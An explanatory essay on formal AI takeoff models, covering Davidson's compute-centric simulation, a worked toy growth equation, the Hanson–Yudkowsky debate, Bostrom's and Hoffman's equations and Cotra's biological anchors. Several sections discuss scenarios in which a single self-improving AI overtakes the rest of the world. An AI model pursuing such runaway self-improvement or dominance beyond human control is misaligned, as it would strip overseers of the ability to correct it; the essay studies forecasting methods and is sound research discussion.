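# Do formal models of AI takeoff tell us more than their assumptions? The methodological dispute since 2013

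## What a takeoff model is and what its critics object to

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from automating a modest share of human mental work to matching or far exceeding people at nearly all of it. The idea goes back to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore build a better machine, which could build a better one still. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Whether it would, and whether it would take months or decades, depends on rates of growth, so some economists and AI researchers have tried to answer these questions with takeoff models. A takeoff model is a set of equations, usually run as a spreadsheet or a simulation, that estimates how fast AI would go from partly useful to far beyond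 human ability.

Critics object to the models' input numbers, equations and output numbers. Defenders mostly grant that the numbers are unreliable but still think the modeling is worthwhile.

### From assumptions to a number of years

Tom Davidson built one of the first full takeoff models in 2023 for Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, count it among the works that founded their field. Davidson measures AI development in effective compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the software. One input is the effective compute needed to train an AI that can do every cognitive task as well as a professional. His median guess is 10^36 operations with 2020 methods. Another input is how much less effective compute is needed for an AI that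 can do only 20% of those tasks, and he guesses 10,000 times less. The remaining inputs govern speed, such as how quickly spending rises, how hard it becomes to improve chips and software further, and how much the tasks AI cannot yet do slow down the rest.

The simulation then advances in small time steps. At each step it multiplies software efficiency, operations per dollar and dollars spent to get the effective compute of the largest training run, which determines the share of tasks that AI can do. It adds the AI's work to the human research effort, calculates how much software and chips improve and spending grows as a result, and carries the new values into the next step. The simulation produces curves for all these quantities, and its main result is the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100%. "Readily" means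 that automation would be profitable and that firms could arrange it within a year if they made it a priority.

A takeoff forecast estimates how long AI takes to go from doing a modest share of cognitive work to doing all of it. A timelines forecast gives a date, such as the year in which AI first matches professionals across the board. Two people can agree on 2040 for that date and still disagree about takeoff, if one expects AI to do a fifth of cognitive work by 2030 and the other expects it only in 2039. Davidson's model produces both kinds of forecast, with a median date of 2043 and a median takeoff of about three years. His summary, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, reports that shortening takeoff by two years, with the difficulty of full automation held fixed, delays full automation by about three years. A shorter takeoff means that AI useful enough to speed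 up research arrives later, so it has less time to help.

A takeoff figure also depends on the start and end points its author chooses. Davidson calls his 20% starting point fairly arbitrary. He thought that a single success such as self-driving cars might account for 5%, and that at 50% AI might already have transformed the economy. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* starts at human-level AI instead, and by that definition Davidson's best guess is less than a year. For AI actually in use in the economy, going from 20% of tasks to more than 95%, his guess is about ten years, provided developers manage to align the AI with human aims. Davidson thus has three different figures, and a reader comparing takeoff forecasts across models has to check their endpoints first.

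### A toy model, worked in full

Leave out chips, spending and the wider economy, and what remains is a loop in which AI does the research that improves AI. One equation is enough to describe it:

dA/dt = k L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of software. Doubling A halves the computing needed for the same result. The left side is the speed at which A rises, L is the amount of research labor, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ sets how much extra labor helps at a given moment. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, and at lower values the gain is smaller because researchers partly get in each other's way. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to describe productivity growth. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys ways of fitting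 it to data and, following earlier economists, singles out the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research effort.

While people do the research, if research labor grows steadily, software eventually grows r times as fast. If the number of researchers stays fixed, software's growth rate falls. With β = 1, for example, software gains the same absolute amount every year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

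When AI does the research, doubling software lets the same chips run twice as much AI labor, so we can set L equal to A. The equation becomes dA/dt = k A^(λ+1−β), and dividing by A gives a growth rate of k A^(λ−β). As software improves, growth slows down if r is below 1, stays constant if r is exactly 1, and speeds up if r is above 1, which happens when λ is larger than β. Cunningham and colleagues derive the same three regimes from a more general setup, and call them fizzling out, exponential growth and self-sustaining acceleration.

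With β = 1 the arithmetic is short. The time to get from A to 2A works out as A^(1−r) (2^(1−r) − 1) / (k(1−r)), for any r other than 1. Start from double the software and only the first factor changes, so each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. Ten doublings, a gain of about a thousandfold, then form a geometric series:

| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling, relative to the one before | 1.149 | 1 | 0.871 |
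| Tenth doubling, relative to the first | 3.5 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Ten doublings, relative to the first | 20.2 | 10 | 5.8 |

For r = 1.2 the sum is (1 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.8706), or 5.8. For r = 0.8 it is (4 − 1) / (1.1487 − 1), or 20.2. If the first doubling takes a year, the whole run takes just under six years when r = 1.2 and about twenty years when r = 0.8.

Each doubling of software doubles the research labor, but it also makes the next doubling twice as large a step. At r = 1.2, doubling the labor multiplies research speed by 2^1.2, about 2.3, so each doubling takes less time than the last. At r = 0.8, research speed rises by a factor of only 1.74, so each doubling takes longer. Small differences in r compound. At r = 1.2, the doubling times form a convergent series, so infinitely many doublings would take only 7.7 times as long as the first. No real software can double infinitely many times,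 so the equation must stop holding somewhere, but it doesn't show where.

### Four charges and a defense

Critics also accuse these models of false precision, meaning that the outputs look far better known than the inputs. The toy model turns a guess about r into "5.8 times the first doubling", and someone who sees only that result cannot tell that it rests on a guess. A commenter raised this objection to *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, which models how far AI progress would run once AI automates software research. One input was the room for fundamental improvement in the brain's learning algorithm, put at 3- to 30-fold. The commenter asked why it could not be 300-fold or 3 million-fold. The modeler conceded that the true uncertainty was "way bigger" than the simulated range, and later removed the word "exactly" from the paper's description of its aim.

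A second complaint is that the models depend on parameters that nobody can test. The toy model needs the value of r when AI does all the research, and no one has observed such a period. Even r for human research is hard to estimate, because it depends on what counts as input. For computer chess, Erdil and colleagues note, one could count the people working on the leading engines or everyone who works on game-playing programs, and in a young field the narrow count often grows far faster. They add that often no measure of input fits the data significantly better than assuming that input has no effect. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, sets r at 1.25 based on Erdil and colleagues' estimates and allows for roughly a factor of ten of uncertainty in β. If that range is centered on the default, it alone would let r vary from about 0.4 to about 4.

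Other critics say that the conclusions are built into the structure. If the modeler sets L = A and a constant r above 1, endless acceleration follows by algebra, and the simulation only displays it. No value of r in the toy model produces a burst of fast progress that later stalls. Cunningham and colleagues, however, think such bursts are likely, because AI will probably speed up some parts of model training much more than others.

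The last objection is that the models neglect discoveries that follow no curve. In the toy model, software improves smoothly with labor, so the equation has no place for a new idea that changes the field within months. The efficiency of Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, made such a jump in 2020, when its developers introduced neural networks, as Erdil and colleagues show in a plot covering 2013 to 2024. Erdil and colleagues respond to the objection by adding random jumps to the equation, which helps describe the past but doesn't predict when the next jump will come or how large it will be. Davidson's framework covers only the improvement and scaling of current methods, and he lists its treatment of progress as continuous among its limitations.

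Defenders of explicit models reply that they expose cruxes, the points a disagreement depends on. Suppose one person expects a thousandfold software gain to take six years and another expects it to take twenty. If both accept the toy model, they find that one believes r = 1.2 and the other 0.8, and they can look for evidence about r. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) had proposed formal models for much this reason, so that history could falsify some of the competing positions. The modeler in the comment thread similarly argued that precise math makes the reasoning transparent and lets others change the assumptions and see what follows. Cunningham and colleagues use their equations to list data that AI companies could publish, including how fast their software efficiency grows, how they divide research spending between staff and computing, and what share of technical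 advances AI produces.

This defense seems strong within limits. It doesn't require the output to be right, so it doesn't support quoting the output as a forecast. It also works only for disagreements that the equations can represent. Someone who rejects L = A can't express that objection by changing a parameter in the toy model.

### Two kinds of uncertainty, and three checks

Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the values in a model, such as whether r is 0.8 or 1.2. Structural uncertainty is doubt about the form of the equations, which changing the values cannot fix. To take a deliberately harsh version of a real worry, suppose that research needs experiments as well as labor, that the stock of chips is fixed, and that labor beyond four times the starting level therefore adds nothing. At r = 1.2, the first two doublings go as before, but then research speed hits its ceiling and each doubling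 takes twice as long as the last. Ten doublings now take about 300 times as long as the first, up from 5.8 times. At r = 0.8, they take about 455 times as long. The difference between the two values of r, which determined the outcome in the original toy model, now matters much less than the added ceiling.

Cunningham and colleagues partly avoid the problem. They think it is unclear how human researchers, AI and experiments combine to produce progress, so they do not commit to one formula. They ask only how strongly progress currently responds to AI capability, which companies might measure repeatedly. This limits how far ahead their analysis applies, because a condition that holds this year may not hold later.

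Modelers commonly check a model in three ways, and each is only a partial check. A Monte Carlo simulation runs the model many times with parameters drawn at random from ranges the modeler chooses. It shows what the modeler's uncertainty implies, which is hard to work out in one's head when several inputs multiply. If r is drawn evenly between 0.8 and 1.2, then in the middle 80% of runs of the toy model, ten doublings take between 6.4 and 17 times as long as the first. Widening the range to 0.4 to 1.6 changes the interval to 3.4 to 68, with the median still at 10, so the spread depends on the range the modeler chose. The simulation also cannot account for possibilities the modeler left out, such as the ceiling on experiments.

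Davidson made the gap visible by publishing his personal beliefs beside his simulation. The figures are years of takeoff in the general economy:

| Percentile | Monte Carlo simulation | Davidson's own belief |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 3 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 10 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 20 |

He adjusted the results by eye, mainly because the simulation leaves out some kinds of sudden progress and various delays in training and deploying AI. This barely changes the median but lengthens both tails. The final forecast combines calculation and judgment, and he says his probabilities are not robust.

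A sensitivity analysis changes a model's inputs or equations and measures how much the output changes. In the toy model with r at 1.2, ten doublings take 5.8 times as long as the first. Halving β raises that to 7.5 times, whereas lowering r to 0.8 raises it to 20, so measuring r is a better use of effort. The method can also test the model's structure, if the modeler thinks to vary it. Davidson's best-guess takeoff lasts about 12 years when only human investment drives progress and about 5 when AI also does some of the work. A sensitivity analysis can't settle which values or equations are correct.

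A backcast runs the model over past years and compares the result with what happened. A model that cannot reproduce the last decade has something wrong with it, but reproducing it is weaker evidence that the model is right, because different parameters can fit the same past. For example, *GATE*'s defaults, λ = 0.4 and β = 0.32, give the same r of 1.25 as λ = 1 and β = 0.8, so both pairs produce identical growth over a long period of steadily growing human research. Once AI does the research, ten doublings take 7.9 times as long as the first under *GATE*'s defaults and 5.8 times as long under the other pair. A backcast also cannot test L = A, since people did most of the research in the years that supply the data.

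## Yudkowsky's 2013 proposal to formalize the intelligence explosion

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, tried to restate Good's argument so that equations could express it. His report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, grew out of a blog debate in late 2008 with the economist Robin Hanson over whether a single AI could improve itself fast enough to overtake the rest of the world. MIRI published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), with the report as its last chapter.

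Economists already had models of sudden growth. In 1998 Hanson modeled an economy in which firms run scanned human brains as software, and concluded that it would double in size within months. Those software workers are no smarter than people, but Yudkowsky wanted to know what happens when smarter minds design still smarter ones. In a 2010 survey he cited, Anders Sandberg had found hardly any models of that process. MIRI released the 93-page report as an open problem in its research program, and Yudkowsky hoped that economists would take it up.

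### The reactor comparison

Yudkowsky's key quantity is the return on cognitive reinvestment. An AI can use its thinking to obtain more computing power or write better algorithms, and either gives it more thinking to use in the next round. He called the subject microeconomics because an AI, like a firm, would look for the investment with the highest return. He described the first nuclear reactor to show why the size of the return matters so much.

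In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. (It is unrelated to the constant k in the toy model.) The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. On December 2, 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago slowly pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite until k reached 1.0006. The neutron level then doubled every two minutes, and the team shut the reactor down after 28 minutes.

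The rise was gentle because about 0.6% of the neutrons come late, from the decay of short-lived fission products. Without them k was only 0.9946. If the immediate, or "prompt", neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the fourteen doublings that took Fermi 28 minutes would have taken 1.4 seconds. Growth depends on both how much each round returns and how soon the returns arrive. An AI that rewrites its own code can reinvest the gain almost at once, whereas one that needs better chips has to wait for them to be made.

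Yudkowsky sketched a future for each range of k. If k is below 1, self-improvement fizzles. The argument for this case is that many computing problems need exponentially more work for each equal step in performance, so w units of work yield a gain of only log(w). With natural logarithms, 1,000 units yield a gain of 6.908. Reinvesting that gain raises it to 6.915, and the next round adds less than 0.00001. Under such returns, millions of copies of a brilliant mathematician would achieve little more than one copy, and companies would find human workers cheaper.

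In a view Yudkowsky roughly attributed to Hanson, k is slightly above 1 and AI gradually speeds up economic growth. The world economy is full of intelligent people who reinvest what they earn, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades. AI workers might do the same at a faster pace, but no single AI would matter much compared with seven billion people.

Yudkowsky himself expected a prompt k far above 1. Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which suggested to him that better brains did not become drastically harder to produce. People have also never been able to enlarge or redesign their own brains, so the human growth record is no evidence of what happens when that becomes possible.

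The comparison with the toy model is loose. A reaction with a fixed k above 1 grows exponentially, which corresponds to r = 1. It has no counterpart to r above 1, where each doubling takes less time than the last. The comparison does illustrate the difference between feedback that exists and feedback that sustains itself, which people still confuse. METR, an organization that assesses risk from advanced AI, noted in *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that some writers use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI capabilities to AI research, while others reserve the term for feedback above some strength.

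Yudkowsky didn't turn any of these scenarios into a finished model, because the historical record seemed to support all of them. Exponentially more computing power gives a fixed chess program only linear gains in its rating. Intel spent exponentially more on each generation of chips, but computing power grew even faster. Scientists publish exponentially more papers, but a cynic could say that progress per year has stayed flat. Yudkowsky concluded that no single growth law governs returns on thinking. Each case describes a different part of a function with many inputs, and a good model would have to reproduce them all. Fermi understood neutrons well enough to calculate in advance that his reactor would become critical between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks, but nobody understood thinking that well.

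### Measured trends or their causes

Yudkowsky illustrated his disagreement with Hanson by describing a conversation he once had with the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil had a chart of Moore's Law, here the steady doubling of computing power per dollar. The chart showed when a $1,000 computer would match one human brain, then a thousand brains, then a billion, all on the same trend. Yudkowsky asked whether the trend could continue unchanged once such minds existed. Kurzweil answered on the spot that machine superintelligence was what would keep it going.

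Yudkowsky thought this had the causes backward. Engineers produce the doublings, so faster engineers should produce them faster. If engineers working at a constant speed double computing speed every 18 months, and then start running on the computers they design, the next doublings take 18, 9, 4.5 months and so on. Computing speed becomes infinite after 36 months. He did not believe that figure, but he did believe progress would be at least as fast as the old trend.

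Hanson's case for staying close to measured trends rests partly on psychology. People predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately from last year's date than from a plan, and the more detail they imagine, the more optimistic and less accurate they become. Psychologists call an estimate from similar past cases the outside view. A story about an AI improving itself is nearly all imagined detail, so Hanson instead looked at four earlier jumps in growth: animal brains, humans, farming and industry. From their pattern he inferred that another jump might be due, that it would take a few years at most, and that the economy would then double every week to every month.

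Because anyone can invent a quantity such as "optimization power", he also wanted to see a new concept explain familiar cases before he relied on it for unfamiliar ones. In a comment under Yudkowsky's *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008), he said that the concepts he relied on most came from the economics of growth. Years later, in *Vet Abstractions*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he still said his main criticism of discussions of AI risk was that they used unvetted concepts.

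Hanson also cited the familiar case of the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson thought that if a small group could get far ahead of the rest of the world through rapid mutual improvement, this one had close to ideal conditions. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. He concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community. Yudkowsky replied that the team's output fed back too weakly into its own abilities, and that he thought this kind of feedback had let human brains take over.

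The best argument on Yudkowsky's side comes from macroeconomics. While the Federal Reserve was trying to restrain inflation, economists observed that inflation and unemployment moved in opposite directions, a relationship known as the Phillips curve. When the Fed accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect inflation, and the curve shifted. In 1976 Robert Lucas drew the general lesson, known as the Lucas critique, that a trend can break when the behavior behind it changes, so forecasters should model that behavior, or "microfoundations".

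Yudkowsky considered an extreme case. Neurons are so slow that physics seems to allow minds that think a million times faster than people. Such a mind would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and as much thinking as would fit between the birth of Socrates and the death of Alan Turing in 21 hours. It is hard to believe that such engineers would need the usual 18 months to develop their next chip. He added that people who take the outside view disagree about which past cases are similar. Kurzweil chose Moore's Law, Hanson chose farming and industry, and one online commenter chose prophecies of a new world, which have never come true.

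Yudkowsky conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data, but claimed that any regular curve of rising difficulty that prevents an explosion would also wrongly imply that human engineers could achieve only slower-than-exponential progress. The toy model contradicts this at r = 0.8, where a steadily growing human workforce produces steady exponential progress, much like Moore's Law, yet progress slows once computers do the research. His claim holds only if chips improved faster than the effort behind them grew. He said as much in his remark about Intel, so the argument depends on the measured value of r. The extreme case shows that a trend can break, but not whether doublings would keep getting shorter.

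Replying to a draft of the report, Hanson wrote that he had left faster and smarter minds out of his 1998 equations, but not because he thought they were negligible. Modelers usually can't avoid leaving out important factors, a point that matters for every later model. Yudkowsky agreed with Hanson, but thought this omission predictably biased the answer toward slow growth.

### Three steps toward formality

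Yudkowsky considered a theory formal to the degree that people can agree on what it predicts while still arguing about whether it is true. Formal theories sometimes give exact predictions, but he expected most of the benefit to come from writing a theory down, which exposes the workings of an argument that someone had so far kept in their head.

In Yudkowsky's proposal, a modeler formalizes a position as a set of growth curves, each relating total investment to output, so that the position's consequences can be calculated. The modeler then states which historical observations bear on which curves, so that history can rule some of them out, and lists any assumptions about how smooth the curves are or how one constrains another. For example, someone who thinks AI will reach human level and stop there has to assume that further progress becomes much harder at just that point.

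Step One is to do this for one speaker at a time. For example, someone who holds that each equal gain in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware has to explain how people can do so much more than chimpanzees with brains only about four times as large. Yudkowsky drew a limited conclusion from this comparison, because most of the difference probably comes from better algorithms. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, so if extra thinking had quickly stopped being useful, a more efficient brain would have shrunk to save energy. Hominid brains grew instead, so he inferred that better algorithms made larger brains more worthwhile, though the growth doesn't show by how much. Step One may show that a position makes no sense under any set of curves, or that it relies on a suspicious kink in one, but it doesn't settle whether an intelligence explosion will happen.

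Step Two combines the positions in one model with shared components. Its main product is a table showing which assumptions lead to which outcomes, and which historical observations seem hard to reconcile with each assumption. Readers could then see, for example, that two people disagree over a single curve, and whether one of them needs an irregularity that the other doesn't.

In Step Three, the modeler tries to work out what a reasonable person should believe given all the evidence. They start with a range of models wide enough that one is probably close to the truth. They give simpler and more regular models more weight, adjust the weights according to how well each model predicts history, and draw samples from the result. A Monte Carlo simulation also draws samples, but here the models that fit history badly have already lost weight, and the samples cover rival equations as well as rival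 parameter values.

Step Three ends with a sensitivity analysis. Yudkowsky added a second check, in which the modeler deletes pieces of the model to see whether the rest can predict them. If it can't, the model has less internal support than it seems to have. Neither check can reveal that the starting range left out the true model. Yudkowsky was aware of this danger, and his only remedy was to start with a wide enough range.

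Yudkowsky expected even a well-executed Step Three to answer only a few questions, mostly with yes or no. He thought it would confirm that AI undergoes a fast intelligence explosion, though he did not claim to know the rate. He doubted that modeling would produce a date. Hans Moravec had forecast strong AI in 1988 by estimating the brain's computing power and extrapolating Moore's Law. Supercomputers reached Moravec's threshold in 2008, earlier than he had predicted, but human-level AI did not appear. In Yudkowsky's words, "a predictable number times an unpredictable number is an unpredictable number." Yudkowsky's own median date differed by 45 years from that of Carl Shulman, who had contributed posts to the 2008 debate.

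These modest expectations protect the proposal against the charge of false precision, but they also raise a doubt about how much a model could change anyone's mind. Yudkowsky wrote that a formal result in favor of an explosion would not alter his plans, since he already believed in one. He said a result against it would be extremely valuable, but admitted he would probably expect to find a mistake in the model, though he would try not to demand more proof for unwelcome results. He would trust a surprising result if he could restate the argument in simple words and if it survived small changes to the model, which is a sensible test.

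### Returns on unknown unknowns

One of Yudkowsky's arguments for fast takeoff is hard to put through any of the three steps. People in the nineteenth century did not foresee molecular nanotechnology, and a superintelligence might likewise find physical possibilities that nobody now suspects. He argued that such unknowns should raise the expected return, because an intelligent agent picks the good surprises and ignores the bad ones. If ten unexplored technologies have payoffs drawn from a bell curve centered on zero, an agent that chooses blindly gains nothing on average, while one that learns the payoffs and takes the best gains about 1.5 standard deviations. The gain depends on the width of the curve, which nobody can measure for discoveries that nobody has thought of.

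Yudkowsky recognized this problem, writing that an argument no evidence could defeat is "insensitive to reality". He was not sure how people could ever discover that there were no unknown returns, if that were the case. Evidence can bear on particular discoveries. For instance, if faster-than-light travel were possible, it would be harder to explain why no aliens have arrived. But he had no procedure for testing the general argument. He insisted that his case for an intelligence explosion did not depend on it, and predicted that critics would ignore this.

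His defense is fair, since critics can use fossil evidence to dispute the argument from evolution, but it doesn't solve the problem for modelers. If they add a term for unknown discoveries, the size they assume for it can determine the result. In 2021 Yudkowsky himself attacked a later forecast partly because it could not account for unforeseen discoveries.

### The small models that followed

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote a growth equation of the kind Yudkowsky had asked for. The system's intelligence is I, and O is optimization power, the effort that people and the system itself put into improving it. Recalcitrance, R(I), is the effort that one more unit of intelligence costs at the current level. In suitable units,

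dI/dt = O / R(I)

Once the AI does nearly all the work on itself, O is roughly equal to I. The outcome then depends on how recalcitrance changes:

| Recalcitrance | Equation | Growth | Each doubling, relative to the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to I | dI/dt = 1 | Linear | 2 |
| Constant | dI/dt = I | Exponential | 1 |
| Falls as 1/I | dI/dt = I² | Infinite in finite time | 0.5 |

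The last row restates Yudkowsky's Moore's Law calculation, in which successive doublings take 18, 9 and 4.5 months. The toy model is the same equation with I raised to the power λ+1−β.

Benjamin Hoffman's *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* questioned the evidence for the last row. Bostrom had cited Moore's Law as an example of rising returns, while mentioning that chipmakers were also putting in more and more resources. Hoffman pointed to a 2013 study of many industries whose costs had fallen exponentially. Production in these industries doubled in less time than costs halved, so growing effort could explain the falling costs. Whether returns are rising depends on how effort is measured. The study counts units produced, while Yudkowsky's remark about Intel, which seems to point the other way, counts money invested.

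Hanson raised a different objection in his Overcoming Bias review of Bostrom's book. He asked how one small project could improve software faster than everyone else combined. He thought intelligence consists of many good mental modules, so there is no single place to improve it. Innovators usually sell access to their improvements, and a project that keeps its improvements secret gives up income it could use to grow. Bostrom's equation has no variable for the rest of the world, so no value of R can represent this objection.

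Hoffman's extension adds trade with the outside world. An AI's intelligence I depends on software S, which it writes itself, and hardware H, which it buys with money it earns by working for others. In one version, I = S^p H^q. The AI puts a share x of its effort into software, which grows at b·I·x, and the rest into earning, so hardware grows at c·I·(1−x). It does best when another hour of either activity adds the same amount of intelligence, which requires S/H = pb/(qc). To keep that ratio, it must grow software and hardware in the same proportion, so x = p/(p+q). If software and hardware matter equally, the AI spends half its effort on paid work, whatever hardware costs. Growth is exponential if p + q = 1, explosive if the sum is larger, and polynomial if it is smaller.

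Hoffman also claimed that the split stays the same when hardware steadily gets cheaper. His calculation holds the price fixed within each small step, so the claim is only approximately true, and only while software improves much faster than hardware prices fall. If the two rates are equal and p = q, the AI has to put two thirds of its effort into earning hardware to keep the balance. A reader can find this mistake only because Hoffman wrote the steps down, which is a small example of the benefit Yudkowsky had promised. The model can't settle Hanson's objection, because it assumes that nobody can buy or sell software improvements, which is what Hanson disputes. Hoffman valued the exercise mainly because it made AI risk feel real to him and "not just verbal", as he wrote in *Lessons learned from modeling AI takeoffs, and a call for collaboration*. The lessons he listed are qualitative, for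 example that better cybersecurity would make it less likely that one project dominates by accident.

Others have kept writing models of this kind. *CS 2881r Week 6 Recursive Self-Improvement*, from a university course, models intelligence, I, as growing with both its current level and the supply of computing power, which in turn grows as I^c. Progress is polynomial if c is below 1, exponential at 1 and explosive above 1.

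Critics of the 2013 report object to this dependence on one constant. A reader of Yudkowsky's announcement argued that if investment worked like a chain reaction, the investor with the highest return would own the Earth by now. Someone suggested in reply that humans had done something like that to other species. Under a later post, *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML*, a commenter called the framework "very spherical cow esque", after the joke about a physicist who simplifies a cow into a sphere. The commenter saw no reason to expect smooth returns from far below human ability to far above it, and thought that different ranges might follow different curves.

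This criticism applies more strongly to the reactor comparison and the small equations than to the three steps, which allow for many curves. Another commenter agreed that returns almost certainly vary, but thought that only the range around current AI systems and those of the next few decades matters in practice.

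## Biological anchors and the problem of unforeseen discoveries

Yudkowsky wrote about unknown discoveries in 2013 without a particular forecast in mind. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, supplied one in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), which estimates when somebody would first be able to afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her model is about timelines, but Davidson took his training requirement of 10^36 operations from her work, so any flaw in how she estimated it carries over to his takeoff model.

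### From brains to a date

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, explained the biological anchors method in plain words in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, on his blog Cold Takes. The method estimates what it would cost to train an AI model as big as a human brain to do the hardest tasks people do, and when that will be cheap enough for someone to try.

Scott Alexander explained the arithmetic in *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022). The brain has about 10^15 synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Each passes about one signal a second, and each signal is roughly equivalent to one arithmetic operation, so a brain performs something like 10^15 operations a second. Cotra compared natural designs with engineered ones and allowed for an AI being ten times less efficient than the brain, which would require 10^16 operations a second. From that she inferred a network with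 10^15 adjustable parameters, about ten thousand times as many as GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020. Past trends suggested that training such a network would take 10^30 operations, multiplied by a factor for how long the AI must wait to learn whether it has done well, for which she tried minutes, hours and years.

Three further estimates ignore the size of the network. A brain that performs 10^15 operations a second performs 10^24 over the 10^9 seconds of childhood and adolescence. For evolution, Cotra multiplied the 10^16 seconds since animals first had neurons by 10^20 animals alive at a time and 10^5 operations a second for each, as if every animal were a tiny worm. The last estimate treats the human genome as the parameters that training has to adjust.

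| Anchor | Operations needed with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^24 | 5% |
| Neural network, feedback after minutes | 10^30 | 20% |
| Neural network, feedback after hours | 10^33 | 30% |
| Neural network, feedback after years | 10^36 | 15% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra's weights on the anchors add up to 90% because she kept the other 10% for the chance that every anchor is far too low, as the research institute Epoch AI explains in its guide to the report.

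In *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, David Roodman, who reviewed the report before its release, mainly criticizes its "ecumenical" approach of mixing the anchors. Mixing preserves all the disagreement between them. The textbook Bayesian rule for combining two bell-curve estimates of the same number is instead to multiply them. Two equally uncertain estimates centered on 10^30 and 10^36 would then become one narrower estimate centered on 10^33, a value that might have been unlikely under both. Mixing seems better if at most one anchor is relevant and nobody knows which.

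The second half of the model covers cost and spending. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 operations, so 10^33 operations would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the number of operations needed every two to three years. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, with the cost doubling every two years after that.

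In a simplified version of the sum, cheaper chips and better algorithms have each cut the cost fourfold by 2025, together bringing it to about $600 trillion. The budget is then too small by a factor of about 600,000, or 19 doublings. Falling costs and rising budgets together narrow the gap by 1.3 doublings a year, so the budget covers the cost around 2040. Cotra's full calculation used ranges for each anchor and gave a later estimate, with a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

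### Earlier forecasts of the same form

In December 2021 Yudkowsky attacked Cotra's report in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a long imaginary dialogue in which he wrote every speaker's lines, including those of one called OpenPhil. Besides the forecasts of Moravec and Kurzweil, he recalled one from around 2006, when somebody online estimated that evolution had used roughly 10^43 operations to produce the brain and concluded that AI was a long way off. Moravec had ignored the computation needed to create a mind, the online forecaster included it, and Cotra replaced evolution with the training of a neural network. Each could claim to have corrected an earlier mistake, but Yudkowsky thought they had all kept the main one, which was to assume that machines and organisms need comparable amounts of some resource.

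Yudkowsky illustrated this with electricity. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect AI to arrive in the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts, because we know that brains and chips use energy very differently. He argued that they also use computation very differently, and that comparing their computation seems reasonable only because we know less about how they use it.

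Karnofsky replied that he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if the evidence for it looked like the evidence for computation. AI would have to improve systematically as it used more power, reach insect-like abilities at around the power an insect uses, and begin to handle vision and speech recognition as it came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's power use. He thought AI had followed this pattern for operations per second. His reply is a good answer to the charge that the anchors are mere analogy, but it supports them only as far as the pattern continues.

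Yudkowsky's historical evidence is also weaker than he made it look. In the comments, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had helped Cotra with the report, pointed out that Moravec had expected sufficient computing power in a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 and in a personal computer by 2030. Another commenter found a passage in Moravec's 1988 book that puts human equivalence forty years away, or about 2028. On that reading, his forecast has not failed yet.

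Yudkowsky also cited Platt's law, a joke that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away, which Cotra's median fits almost exactly. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky answered that neither the law nor the comparison with past forecasts does much to undermine the report. A suspicious median is a reason to check the inputs more closely, but it doesn't show which of them is wrong.

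### Why a new method would spoil the estimate

Yudkowsky's main argument, which doesn't rely on the track record, is that a new method can change the computing power needed for human-level AI by an amount that no one can state in advance. He wrote that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a builder needs at each level of knowledge. Available computing power is easy to graph. Nobody can graph the growth of knowledge, and people know almost nothing about how the computing power needed varies with it.

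He used the Netflix Prize, a contest with a million-dollar award for better predictions of film ratings, to show how recent today's approach to AI is. The winning entry in 2007 averaged 107 different models. The winners did not train one much larger model instead because researchers then had no standard way to get better results from far more computing power. A forecaster in 2007 could not have extrapolated the cost of giant training runs, because no one yet did AI that way.

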